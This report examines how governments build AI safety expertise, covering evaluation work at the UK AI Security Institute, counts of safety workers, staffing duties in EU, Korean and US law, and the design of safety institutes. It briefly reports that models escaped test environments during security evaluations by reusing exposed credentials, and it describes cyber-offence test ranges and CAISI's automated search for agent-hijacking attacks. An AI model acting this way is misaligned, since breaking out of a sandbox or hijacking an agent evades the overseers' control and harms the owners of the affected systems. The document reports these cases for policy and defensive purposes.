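# How Governments Can Build an AI Safety Workforce: Law, Training, Hiring, Retention and Safety Institutes

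## What AI safety work is and why governments need people who can do it

AI safety work is research, testing and oversight meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The harm may come from people who misuse a system, for instance to break into computer networks, or from a system that its developers can no longer control. Most people who do this work are at companies, universities and non-profits. Since 2023 governments have been hiring them too, mostly for safety institutes, which are public bodies that mainly study and test advanced AI. The most frequent example below is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

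AI safety work is much narrower than what governments usually mean by "AI skills". A general skills policy teaches people to use AI at work or increases the number of engineers who can build it. Even those engineers are hard to count. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, begins with the problem that existing measures of the AI workforce lump together roles with very different skill requirements. A country could have plenty of AI users and engineers and still have nobody in government who can tell whether a new model would help a criminal shut down a hospital.

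The same gap exists inside the civil service. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, helped develop a course on frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) that has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. A foundational course like that should help officials understand test results better, but it won't enable them to run tests themselves.

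### Three jobs, followed through one test

Much of a safety institute's technical work is model evaluation, which is structured testing of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. For example, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested how well it could attack computer networks.

Well before the model arrives, a researcher has to turn a vague question such as "is it dangerous?" into something measurable. AISI already had capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag", but these test one skill at a time, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. So the researchers designed "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. They estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it,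 as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains. The researchers had to decide what counts as a step, how to credit partial progress and whose working time to use for comparison, and the main result depends on all of those choices.

An engineer then builds the network, connects the model and runs it many times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It took over the whole network in three of them and completed 22 steps on average; the next best model averaged 16. Evaluators need to read failed attempts as closely as successful ones. Mythos Preview never finished a second range, which simulated industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-IT sections, so AISI drew no conclusion about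 its skill with industrial equipment. Scores were still rising when the tokens ran out, and a higher limit would probably have raised them further.

The engineer's job also includes keeping the model inside the test environment, which is apparently quite hard. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

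The third job is done by an official, who turns "three out of ten" into a decision. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the UK's technology secretary and security minister wrote to business leaders about the result. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), asked them to put cyber risk on the board's agenda, obtain a basic government-backed security certificate and sign up for a free warning service. The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services.

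Kendall and Jarvis's letter called the model "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any that AISI had assessed before. Ofcom's letter cited the same evaluation but called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Both wordings are defensible, since AISI had found continued improvement on the single-skill challenges and significant improvement on the multi-step attacks. But a network operator deciding how much to spend on defence would take a different message from each. AISI had also warned that its test range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended system. Officials need to understand the test to know which of these details matter.

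Government decisions about AI can have large effects. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government, rather than any technical or business problem.

This work has to be redone as models improve. After April AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs between 10 and 13 November, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The company's cyber safeguards were off and the set-up contained a misconfiguration, but AISI's chief executive, Henry de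 Zoete, still wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows that the range still separates the new models from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. But because GPT-6.2 Astra passed every run, the pass rate can't separate it from anything stronger. A government that wants to keep measuring new models therefore needs people who are already building the next test, which is an argument for permanent staff over a one-off project.

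### How many people do this work

The most detailed recent count of AI safety workers, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar roles. The comparable figure for 2022 was about 400. No reliable update had appeared by spring 2026.

The method was simple. The compiler listed every AI safety organisation that web searches and an AI research tool turned up, 70 technical and 45 non-technical, then visited their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. Adding up the main government bodies on the list gives 135 people, or about one in eight:

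| Body | Technical | Policy and governance |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | 50 | 25 |
| AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | none listed | 50 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US safety institute | none listed | 10 |

The government figure is too low. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, at least double the number in the count, though it may have hired some of them since September 2025. Using AISI's number raises the government total to at least 185, or around one in six. The list also omits the safety institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada.

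Other errors make the count too low in some places and too high in others. It leaves out people who do safety research without a safety label, probably including many academics, and it omits many Chinese groups. It includes governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. It also overstates the number of safety staff at some broad research institutes and lists one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The total is best read as one or two thousand people, and the government share as a few hundred at most.

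*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, estimates that the top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 researchers. That figure is also rough, and some of the 5,000 must themselves work on safety. Taken at face value, it means there are about eight company researchers for every technical safety worker worldwide. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

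### The pipeline, and who controls each stage

A workforce pipeline is the series of stages by which a person becomes and stays a safety worker, and governments run very little of it. The stages are education, specialised training, job placement and retention.

Universities control the first stage because they decide what a computer science degree covers and whom to admit. A government that pays for more places will wait years for the graduates.

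Non-profits provide most specialised training. MATS Research, one of the best known, relies on philanthropic donors to run fellowships in which newcomers work on a research project under an experienced mentor. Those donors and mentors do more than any ministry to determine which kinds of safety workers the field produces.

Employers decide who gets placed, and hiring is a bottleneck. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, a few of them in government. Their common complaint was a shortage of senior people able to supervise juniors. Organisations that can't supervise hire only people who barely need it, and they trust a recommendation from a colleague they know more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship therefore works as a long audition. These are impressions from interviews, with thinner coverage of governance roles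 than of technical ones, but they suggest that public funding for more trainees may only increase competition for the same few supervised jobs.

AI companies have a further advantage at this stage. Interviewees distinguished safety research from building safety measures into a commercial product without making it worse at everything else. Companies tend to fill these product roles with their own engineers, and people outside the companies have almost no way to learn this work.

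Retention also depends on the employer, but a public employer competes against whatever the companies are paying. The state does control its own hiring rules, promotion ladders and security clearances, and Wallich told GovInsider that all three have got in the way of technical recruitment. Only the state can provide direct experience of government, which MATS Research found was the main skills gap among governance candidates. People learn which agencies exist, how a rule gets made and when a politician will listen by working in government.

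### Why the companies' own tests are not enough

Companies already test their models, with more staff and deeper access than any public body has. One reason for governments to repeat some of this testing is that companies know more about their models than regulators do. A developer knows how it trained a model and what went wrong along the way, while a regulator without technical staff may not know what to ask or how to judge the answer.

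Companies also have a stake in the result, because a reassuring finding makes it easier to launch a product and an alarming one can advertise how powerful the product is. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people disagreed about what the announcement meant, and according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments concluded that they needed independent verification. AISI could provide it because it had run the same cyber tests since 2023 and could compare the model directly with its predecessors. Kendall and Jarvis relied on this ability when they told businesses that the institute gives the government an "independently verified" assessment.

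Companies also choose what to publish. The treaty proposal's estimate of 5,000 researchers is rough partly because Anthropic and xAI do not disclose enough about how many technical staff they have. If outsiders can't find out even that, they are unlikely to learn about an unflattering test result unless they can run the tests themselves.

Commentators in Washington have made the same argument. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argues for ensuring that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls on the federal government to start rebuilding its own expertise now.

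AISI's Zero Energy results supported the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI had already given its own model. Independent confirmation is useful because ministers could act on the Mythos result within days. But AISI is only partly independent. Its recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, offers candidates "pre-release access to multiple frontier models", and that access depends on the companies' cooperation. Wallich also points out that some risks appear only once a model is in wide use, so testing before release won't catch them.

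### Could a government buy the expertise instead?

A sceptic might agree that governments need these experts but ask why they have to be civil servants. Governments buy most specialist work, so they could hire contractors or rely on external auditors, meaning people or firms outside an AI company who check its safety claims.

IT consulting firms employ hundreds of thousands of people each, and may already have enough staff who could do AI assurance work. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) investigates how many could. Its researchers assembled a worldwide sample of machine-learning consultancies, estimated from LinkedIn CVs how many staff had research ability, and then set a work trial lasting several days, with AI agents as one of the benchmarks. If even a small fraction of that workforce is good enough, a government could contract in months for skills that would take years to train,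 and avoid disputes over public-sector pay. The MATS Research interviews also support scepticism about building a permanent government team, because if some safety skills can only be learned inside the leading companies, such a team will always lack them.

*Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026) raises a broader doubt and quotes the technology expert Samm Sacks, who says that "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders". That is true, but it is a stronger argument against governments acting alone than against governments having experts. Two states that want to cooperate on a test each need someone who can interpret the other's results.

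The case for buying in expertise is stronger, and AISI does some of this. It built Zero Energy with a private security firm, SpecterOps. But AISI's own staff were the client, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Without those people, nobody in government could have specified the range, noticed if it was badly built, or judged what twelve successes out of twelve meant given a misconfigured set-up. A contractor may also want the AI companies as clients. Outside firms can add many people to a competent government team, but they are a poor substitute for one. That team does not necessarily have to be large.

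## What AI laws say about expert staff

A law can help a government create, fund and keep a team of experts in four ways. It can require the government to have qualified staff, and it can provide money. It can grant special hiring powers, such as permission to appoint a specialist without the usual civil-service competition. It can also require regular reports on staffing, so that outsiders can check whether the government has hired qualified staff.

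A law can impose a staffing duty, provide money, grant hiring powers or require a report, and it may do one of these without the others. An authority that has the duty but no money can't hire anyone, and even with money it may take a year to fill a post if it lacks hiring powers. A report costs little, but it helps only if someone who can act on it reads it.

| | Duty to have qualified staff | Money | Special hiring powers | Reports on staffing |
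|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 70 | Yes, for national authorities | States must provide "adequate" resources; no sum | None | Every two years, to the European Commission |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Minister may train specialists | Government must secure funds; no sum | Minister may act to attract foreign specialists | Surveys of the AI industry's workforce |
| US bills of 2026 | Would put CAISI into law, with no staffing level in the House bill | House bill authorises $10 million for 2027 | Both bills extend a power to appoint technical experts | Yearly budget report (House bill); audits (Senate bill) |

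### The EU's staffing duty

The EU's AI Act splits enforcement between the EU's AI Office and national competent authorities, which each member state names. The AI Office handles general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into products. The national authorities handle most other AI systems. Each state needs at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems on sale or in use there, and at least one notifying authority, which vets the organisations that certify high-risk systems.

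Article 70(3) of the law requires states to give these authorities adequate money, equipment and people, according to the European Commission's *Article 70* page as of July 2026. Each authority must have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available" whose expertise includes an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, as well as knowledge of existing standards and law. States must assess these requirements every year and update them if necessary.

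The article doesn't specify how many people are "sufficient", or in what mix. A team of five data-protection lawyers and one engineer could plausibly claim to cover the whole list. A state could also argue that "permanently available" includes experts on long contracts or on secondment from other employers, as well as permanent employees. But the phrase makes it hard to rely on a consultant hired for a single case.

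The duty also leaves out the staff who matter most for frontier models. It covers national authorities, but the AI Office oversees these models and risks such as cyber offence and loss of control. The Office is part of a Commission department and draws on that department's staff, so its size depends on the Commission's budget and on how well it recruits.

Paragraph 6 requires each state to tell the Commission, by 2 August 2025 and every two years after that, how much money and how many staff its authorities have and whether it considers them adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, a committee of member-state representatives, which can discuss them and make recommendations. States must publish contact details for their authorities, but Article 70 doesn't require anyone to publish the staffing reports, so the public may not be able to learn whether a market surveillance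 authority has anyone who could test a model.

### How the member states complied

The deadline for naming the authorities was also 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* surveyed official websites, draft laws and press reports. A week before the deadline, it found that 13 of the 27 member states had not publicly announced their authorities, including France, the Netherlands, Austria and Sweden. Twenty-one had not yet submitted an implementing law.

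The researchers found plans for the other 14 states, but only 12 were official. Bulgaria's came from a minor party, and Germany's was a draft from before a federal election. The researchers relied on public documents and machine translation, so they may have missed decisions governments made in private.

The delays had little to do with a shortage of experts. France reportedly spent months settling which agency would get which powers. Luxembourg's government sent parliament a bill months before the deadline, but parliament was still reviewing it when the deadline arrived. An early election delayed Germany. Still, each delay probably held up hiring, because an agency can hardly recruit for work it may not be assigned. States' first staffing reports were due on the same day as the names of their authorities, so a state that had not chosen an authority had no staff to report.

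*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* counts authorities but not their staff. It found that governments mostly gave the work to existing bodies, often including data protection regulators, and seldom created new ones. An existing regulator can start sooner because it already has lawyers and inspectors. But using existing bodies also lets a government comply by just adding a line to somebody's job description, and without published headcounts, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done more.

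The AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act's main rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices and transparency on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), included a reminder that enforcement would depend on states "ensuring that national competent authorities are properly designated and adequately resourced". The reminder came a year after the deadline, so it seems to be a complaint about states that had missed it.

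### The scientific panel and the literacy duty

The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities, so states without their own experts can still get advice. By August 2026 the panel had 60 members, the maximum, and had held its first meeting. It handles alerts about models that may pose large-scale risks and helps develop tools and methods for assessing them. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, a role that includes model testing.

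Panel members serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of the companies that provide AI. Each member state, plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, can have between one and three members, and people from other countries can hold at most a fifth of the 60 seats, or 12. One member from each of the 30 countries would fill half the panel. These rules spread contacts widely, which should help small countries that have no specialists. They also narrow the choice of experts in an already small field, many of whose members work in the United States and Britain.

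The panel probably adds few people to the field, since its members were already experts, but it gives more governments access to them. An authority with a hard case can now ask them for advice, though 60 advisers can't do the routine inspection and testing for 27 countries.

Article 4 of the Act, on "AI literacy", is mostly irrelevant to building an expert workforce in government. It originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood those systems well enough. In the proposal that led to the 2026 amendments, the Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training. Under either wording, the training is for people who operate and use AI at work, so it does not give regulators more evaluators.

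### South Korea's "may" and "shall"

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers more of the workforce pipeline than Article 70 does. It has articles on a safety institute, research institutes, training specialists and attracting foreign specialists, but it leaves more to the minister's discretion.

The firm duty in South Korea's AI law is in Article 6, which requires the science minister to draw up and carry out a national AI plan every three years. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists talent development among the plan's contents. The OECD's English summary says the minister "may" establish the plan, but the Korean text that ITIF quotes uses *hayeoya handa*, which means "must".

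Training the people in the plan is optional, although Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, a legal guide to the original Act, lists it among the government's "key obligations". According to the guide, the minister "may train specialized personnel" under Article 21 and may adopt policies to secure expertise from abroad. The article's stated purpose is to develop AI and promote the industry, so a programme that trained only product engineers would fit it.

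CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation with a short introduction, also highlights the incentives for foreign experts. South Korea has been working on fast visa routes for them, called the Top-Tier visa and the K-Tech Pass. *주요국 AI 인재 양성 및 유치 정책* (2025), by 윤 and 진, two researchers at a Korean software policy institute, compares the country's talent policies with those of the United States, China, Britain and Japan. They found that South Korea was still short of AI specialists and was losing more of them abroad than it gained, despite national programmes going back to 2019. They wrote before the Act took effect, so their findings aren't evidence against the law itself, but they do suggest that another general permission to train people won't achieve much.

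Article 12 tasks the safety institute with analysing risks, developing evaluation standards and techniques, and cooperating with other countries. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that the institute opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the Act. The Act therefore wasn't the reason the institute hired its first staff, though a place in statute may make the institute harder to close. ITIF wanted lawmakers to also authorise the institute to test AI systems already in use in high-impact sectors and publish the findings. That would add technical work and require hiring people to do it.

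Lawmakers amended the Act before it took effect, and again the law followed decisions the government had already made. The official English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2026), includes a new Article 22-2 on the "establishment and support of AI research institutes" and a new Article 22-3 on research institutions "for securing AI technology". The amendment combined nine bills and wrote into law a national research institute that the government had previously announced, MLex (2025) reported. Digital Today described the change as creating "a basis" for such an institute. A legal basis is useful to a ministry that wants to spend money, but it does not in itself provide staff. An institute for securing AI technology may also employ people who build AI and few or none who test its safety.

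The same amendment provided for support for AI specialists, which took effect immediately, on 22 January. The parts on public procurement and several other subjects needed detailed rules first and had a start date of 21 July, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The specialist provisions may have needed no detailed rules because they commit the government to little.

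Article 37 requires the government to secure funds for its plans, and ITIF puts the AI budget for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won, up from 3.3 trillion in 2025. That total covers all government AI spending, so we can't tell from it how much went to the safety institute or to training evaluators. The current national plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (the Korea AI Action Plan, 2026), has twelve priority fields. The third is "securing core AI talent", and none of the twelve has safety in its name.

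Article 38 also requires the government to run regular surveys, and the draft rules that ITIF examined listed the supply of and demand for AI workers among the topics. If safety specialists are counted separately, the surveys could reveal a shortage of them. But the surveys cover the industry, so parliament wouldn't learn from them how many experts the ministry or the safety institute employs.

### The American bills

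CAISI, the US safety institute, is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. No law had established CAISI, so the executive branch could rename it in June 2025 without a vote in Congress. In early 2026, members of Congress proposed two bills to establish it in law.

Under Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, NIST's director "shall establish" the centre, "subject to the availability of appropriations". The bill authorises $10 million for 2027 and no specific sum for later years. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriation. Congress could pass the bill, appropriate nothing, and leave the director with no duty to establish the centre. The centre's legal basis would expire after six years.

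The centre "may" test AI systems, but it doesn't have to. The director "shall" carry out a vaguer set of duties, which are to support research on risks, assess scenarios that could threaten economic or national security, and use existing computing and other resources. The centre could not require companies to hand over data, so even a large staff of evaluators would depend on companies to share it voluntarily.

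The bill's most useful provision for staffing may be a small amendment that extends NIST's power to hire "critical technical experts" from five years to seven. The director would also send two congressional committees a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and measures of success. The report wouldn't have to include a headcount, although a committee could ask for one.

Lieu's bill also has a title on education, whose headings include National Science Foundation scholarships and fellowships in AI, centres of AI excellence at community colleges, and preparation for school teachers. None of the headings mentions AI safety, so these programmes would mainly enlarge the general pool of people with AI skills. Some of those people might later train as evaluators, but none of the headings refers to a programme that would help them do so.

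Senator Todd Young's bill, S. 3952, would also create the centre at NIST, along with a programme of shared facilities for testing AI. According to congress.wiki, an unofficial legislative tracker, it would extend NIST's expert-hiring power through 2035, much longer than the two years Lieu's bill would add. It would also have federal auditors report on the work. This combination of lasting hiring power and outside checks is closer to what a permanent team needs, though most of the bill's activities are voluntary.

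Both bills were at an early stage in spring 2026. The tracker showed no progress on Young's bill between its introduction on 26 February and the start of May, and Lieu's text, dated 21 April, still had no bill number. A separate proposal, the AI Talent Act, concerns federal recruitment more broadly.

### Does a duty matter without money or hiring powers?

A sceptic would say that a legal duty to have "adequate" staff changes nothing on its own, because it will not get a finance ministry to release money or an engineer to take a pay cut.

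Much of the evidence supports sceptics who doubt that AI laws lead governments to hire expert staff. Britain staffed AISI without an AI law requiring it to, and South Korea opened its institute before it had an AI law. The EU has the strictest staffing duty, but many of its governments were late even in naming an authority, which costs far less than staffing one.

A new law can temporarily worsen a staff shortage by creating work before the government has hired people to do it. The detailed rules under South Korea's AI Basic Act include the criteria for "high-impact" AI, which determine which companies face extra obligations. The ministry responsible had only one official to write these rules, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law*, which compared this with 140 dedicated staff in the EU.

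Another problem with the EU's duty is that it applies to 27 governments at once. If each hired five people with an in-depth understanding of AI, that would be 135 people, as many as the 2025 count found in the main government bodies. Not all of them would need to be safety researchers, since national authorities mostly deal with ordinary AI products. But unless somebody also trains more specialists, many of the 135 would have to come from universities, companies or other public bodies, and the duty would move experts around Europe without adding any.

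Defenders of such duties reply that courts, auditors and parliaments can enforce them, though courts can mainly enforce the precise parts. The Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law, and a state that has named no authority has no real defence. It is much harder to prove that a state has too few experts. A government with three experts would argue that three is enough for a country of its size, and the judges would have no required number to hold it to.

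Auditors and parliaments can do more, because of the yearly assessment in Article 70. If an assessment concludes that a national authority needs eight engineers and the budget pays for two, an audit office can compare the two numbers, and an opposition politician can ask the minister to explain the gap. Because of the legal duty, the minister can't just answer that staffing is a question of priorities and has to explain why the government isn't meeting a requirement that it assessed for itself.

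The weakness is that the state that pays for the staff also assesses how many it needs, so a government that expects a shortfall can write a modest assessment. The two-yearly reports then go to a board of representatives from the same governments, few of whom will be eager to criticise a neighbour while their own authority is short of people. A small amendment could require states to publish how many posts each authority has, how many are vacant, and how many of its staff can run a technical test. This would cost almost nothing and make it easier to spot officials who have only been given new titles.

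This kind of accountability can add pressure for a bigger budget, but it doesn't supply the money. ITIF warns that under South Korea's Act, companies may produce large numbers of risk reports for regulators who lack the expertise to test the systems described. The same could happen in any EU country whose authority exists in law but has little capacity to act. The next EU staffing reports are due by 2 August 2027, after a full year of enforcement. By then, governments should at least know how many cases their authorities were unable to pursue.

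## How governments have set up AI safety institutes

Most governments set up their safety institutes by executive decision and legislated later, if at all. They could move fast because they attached each institute to an existing organisation, such as a ministry, a measurement agency or a university. The host is usually the legal employer, so its rules determine how the institute hires, whether its researchers are civil servants, and who can redirect or close the team.

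| Country | Form | Where the researchers come from |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Directorate of the science ministry | The ministry's own staff, plus outside teams on grants |
| United States | Centre inside NIST, the measurement agency | Federal employees, guest researchers and partner organisations |
| South Korea | Unit of a state-funded research institute | The research institute's staff and new hires |
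| Singapore | Centre at a university | University researchers |
| Japan | Small office inside an IT agency, serving many ministries | A core team, with specialists elsewhere in government |
| Canada | Office in the industry ministry that works through a research funder and a national laboratory | Academics on grants and government scientists |
| India | Central hub with partner institutions | Researchers at the partners |
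| Australia | Unit of the industry ministry | The ministry's own staff |

The British and American institutes have the longest records. Both date from November 2023 and had similar aims. Three years later, the British institute (AISI) has around 200 staff, while the American one has no permanent head.

### The United Kingdom: a directorate inside a ministry

Britain started with a taskforce. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for work on foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth later reported that the science ministry had just one full-time frontier AI researcher at the time. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

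AISI was a directorate, an ordinary division of a ministry with no separate legal existence. Ministers could therefore give it money and posts without a new law, and its staff could brief ministers without going through another agency. The civil service's regulator also let AISI appoint some specialists without the usual open competition.

Ministers can change a directorate just as easily. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a team on criminal misuse. Parliament did not vote on these changes. They don't seem to have harmed the technical work much. The institute's June 2026 job notice, *Director AISI*, lists a research agenda that still includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and control (limiting the damage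 from systems that don't).

Sources differ on AISI's size. A figure from August 2025 put it at about 250 people, 90 of them technical, while the job notice gives approximately 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. If both are right, AISI shrank by a fifth in under a year while adding technical staff, whose share rose from just over a third to about half. But one total may include contractors and secondees whom the other leaves out. The notice may also contain old text, because it describes AISI's achievements "in less than two years" when the institute was more than two and a half years old. Around 200 is still the best current figure because it comes from the employer and is more recent.

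According to the notice, two equal co-leaders run the institute. The chief research officer leads on science and technical capability, and the director leads on policy, national security and operations. This probably helps recruitment, because researchers can work for another researcher and leave most dealings with Whitehall to others.

Several of AISI's leaders changed jobs in 2026. Oliver Ilott, its first director, had gone on to head the ministry's emerging technology and AI group. In August he was appointed to lead an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the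 taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Ilott and Leung both kept a role in government, so the state retained their expertise and brought it closer to the Prime Minister. One benefit of hosting an institute in a ministry is that people can move between the institute and the offices that use its results.

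The ministry's rules also narrow the pool of candidates. The director's post was open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and some European and Turkish nationals. Americans were not eligible, though most leading AI companies are American.

### Has AISI added people or moved them?

Much of AISI's growth came from hiring people who already had the skills. AISI advertises that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such hiring gave the British government many more experts than the one Hogarth found, although it did not increase the number worldwide. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector, and that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities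 by testing models before release.

AISI's research grants are more likely to have added people to the field. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with several partners, including Canada's safety institute and Anthropic. By June 2026 the project had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world, or around £450,000 per team. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, the grants pay for about 270 years of one person's work, or nearly three years for a technical staff of 100.

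A grant allows a mathematician or computer scientist to start working on alignment without leaving a university or passing a civil-service interview. Grants also fund people in countries whose citizens AISI might struggle to employ. Some recipients were surely safety researchers already, so not everyone on the grants is new to the field. Unlike AISI's own staff, recipients don't have to interrupt their work to answer urgent questions from ministers.

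Cavanaugh and Camilleri also describe a cluster of British think tanks and firms that has emerged around AISI and the Bletchley summit, though two of the organisations they name, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Faculty, are older than AISI. They credit the cluster with 12,500 jobs. Few of these can be AI safety jobs in the narrow sense, because the September 2025 count found only about 1,100 safety workers worldwide. Most are probably in the broader business of checking that ordinary AI products work and comply with the law.

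Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI against becoming a research funder because they worry about overstretching its technical staff. The concern is reasonable, because choosing and following 60 teams takes time from senior people who could be designing tests. But if the aim is to enlarge the field, the grants may be the last thing AISI should cut. They also suggest turning Inspect, AISI's free software for running model evaluations, into an industry standard. Several other safety institutes already use it, and evaluators who know it can move between employers more easily.

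AISI needs models to test, however large its technical staff, but has no legal power to obtain them. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days. Its staff could presumably build tests and study older models in the meantime. But pre-release access is one of the main things AISI offers recruits instead of a company salary, and the episode showed that a foreign government can interrupt it. If this happened regularly, AISI would probably find it harder to hire.

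### The United States: a centre inside a standards agency

The American institute began as part of NIST, which develops voluntary standards and does not regulate AI companies. This made it easier for companies to work with the institute, since they had less to fear from it than from a regulator. Being part of NIST also put the institute fairly low in the government, as one centre in an agency of the Commerce Department.

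The US AI Safety Institute's first crisis came from a personnel rule. New US civil servants serve a probationary period during which the government can dismiss them much more easily. On the first day of the Trump administration in January 2025, the federal personnel office suggested in a memo that agencies consider firing employees on probation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) points out that almost all of the institute's staff were on probation, so the measure could have destroyed the institute without anybody deciding to close it. The office later clarified that it was not directing agencies to fire these employees, and the threatened dismissals did not happen.

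Any new institute that hires through the ordinary American civil service has this weakness, because nearly everyone in it is new. Hiring experienced officials would not necessarily have helped, since probation can also apply to people who transfer from another agency or are promoted to management.

The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and changed its mission. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre is now industry's main contact in government for testing and concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also has tasks that have little to do with preventing serious harm, such as assessing the state of international competition and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Because these tasks take up staff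 time, even a reliable headcount for the centre would overstate the number of people who do AI safety work.

The administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment call from December 2025. The centre was still small and was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber experts and biologists for its offices in Washington and San Francisco. Recruits could join as federal employees or guest researchers, or work with the centre through a non-profit.

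CAISI made up for its small size by working with companies, universities and other government agencies, NIST (2026) told its outside advisers in March 2026. Agreements with AI companies gave CAISI access to models before and after release, and waived the terms of service so that staff could legally try to break the safeguards. Separate agreements with evaluators and universities, including METR, SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon, gave it access to private benchmarks. CAISI also chaired a taskforce of specialists from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health.

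The centre also automated some of the work. To test whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent working in somebody's email and documents, CAISI built a copy of an office software suite and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It built another system that searches for effective attacks by repeatedly modifying the ones that work best, so staff don't have to invent each attack by hand.

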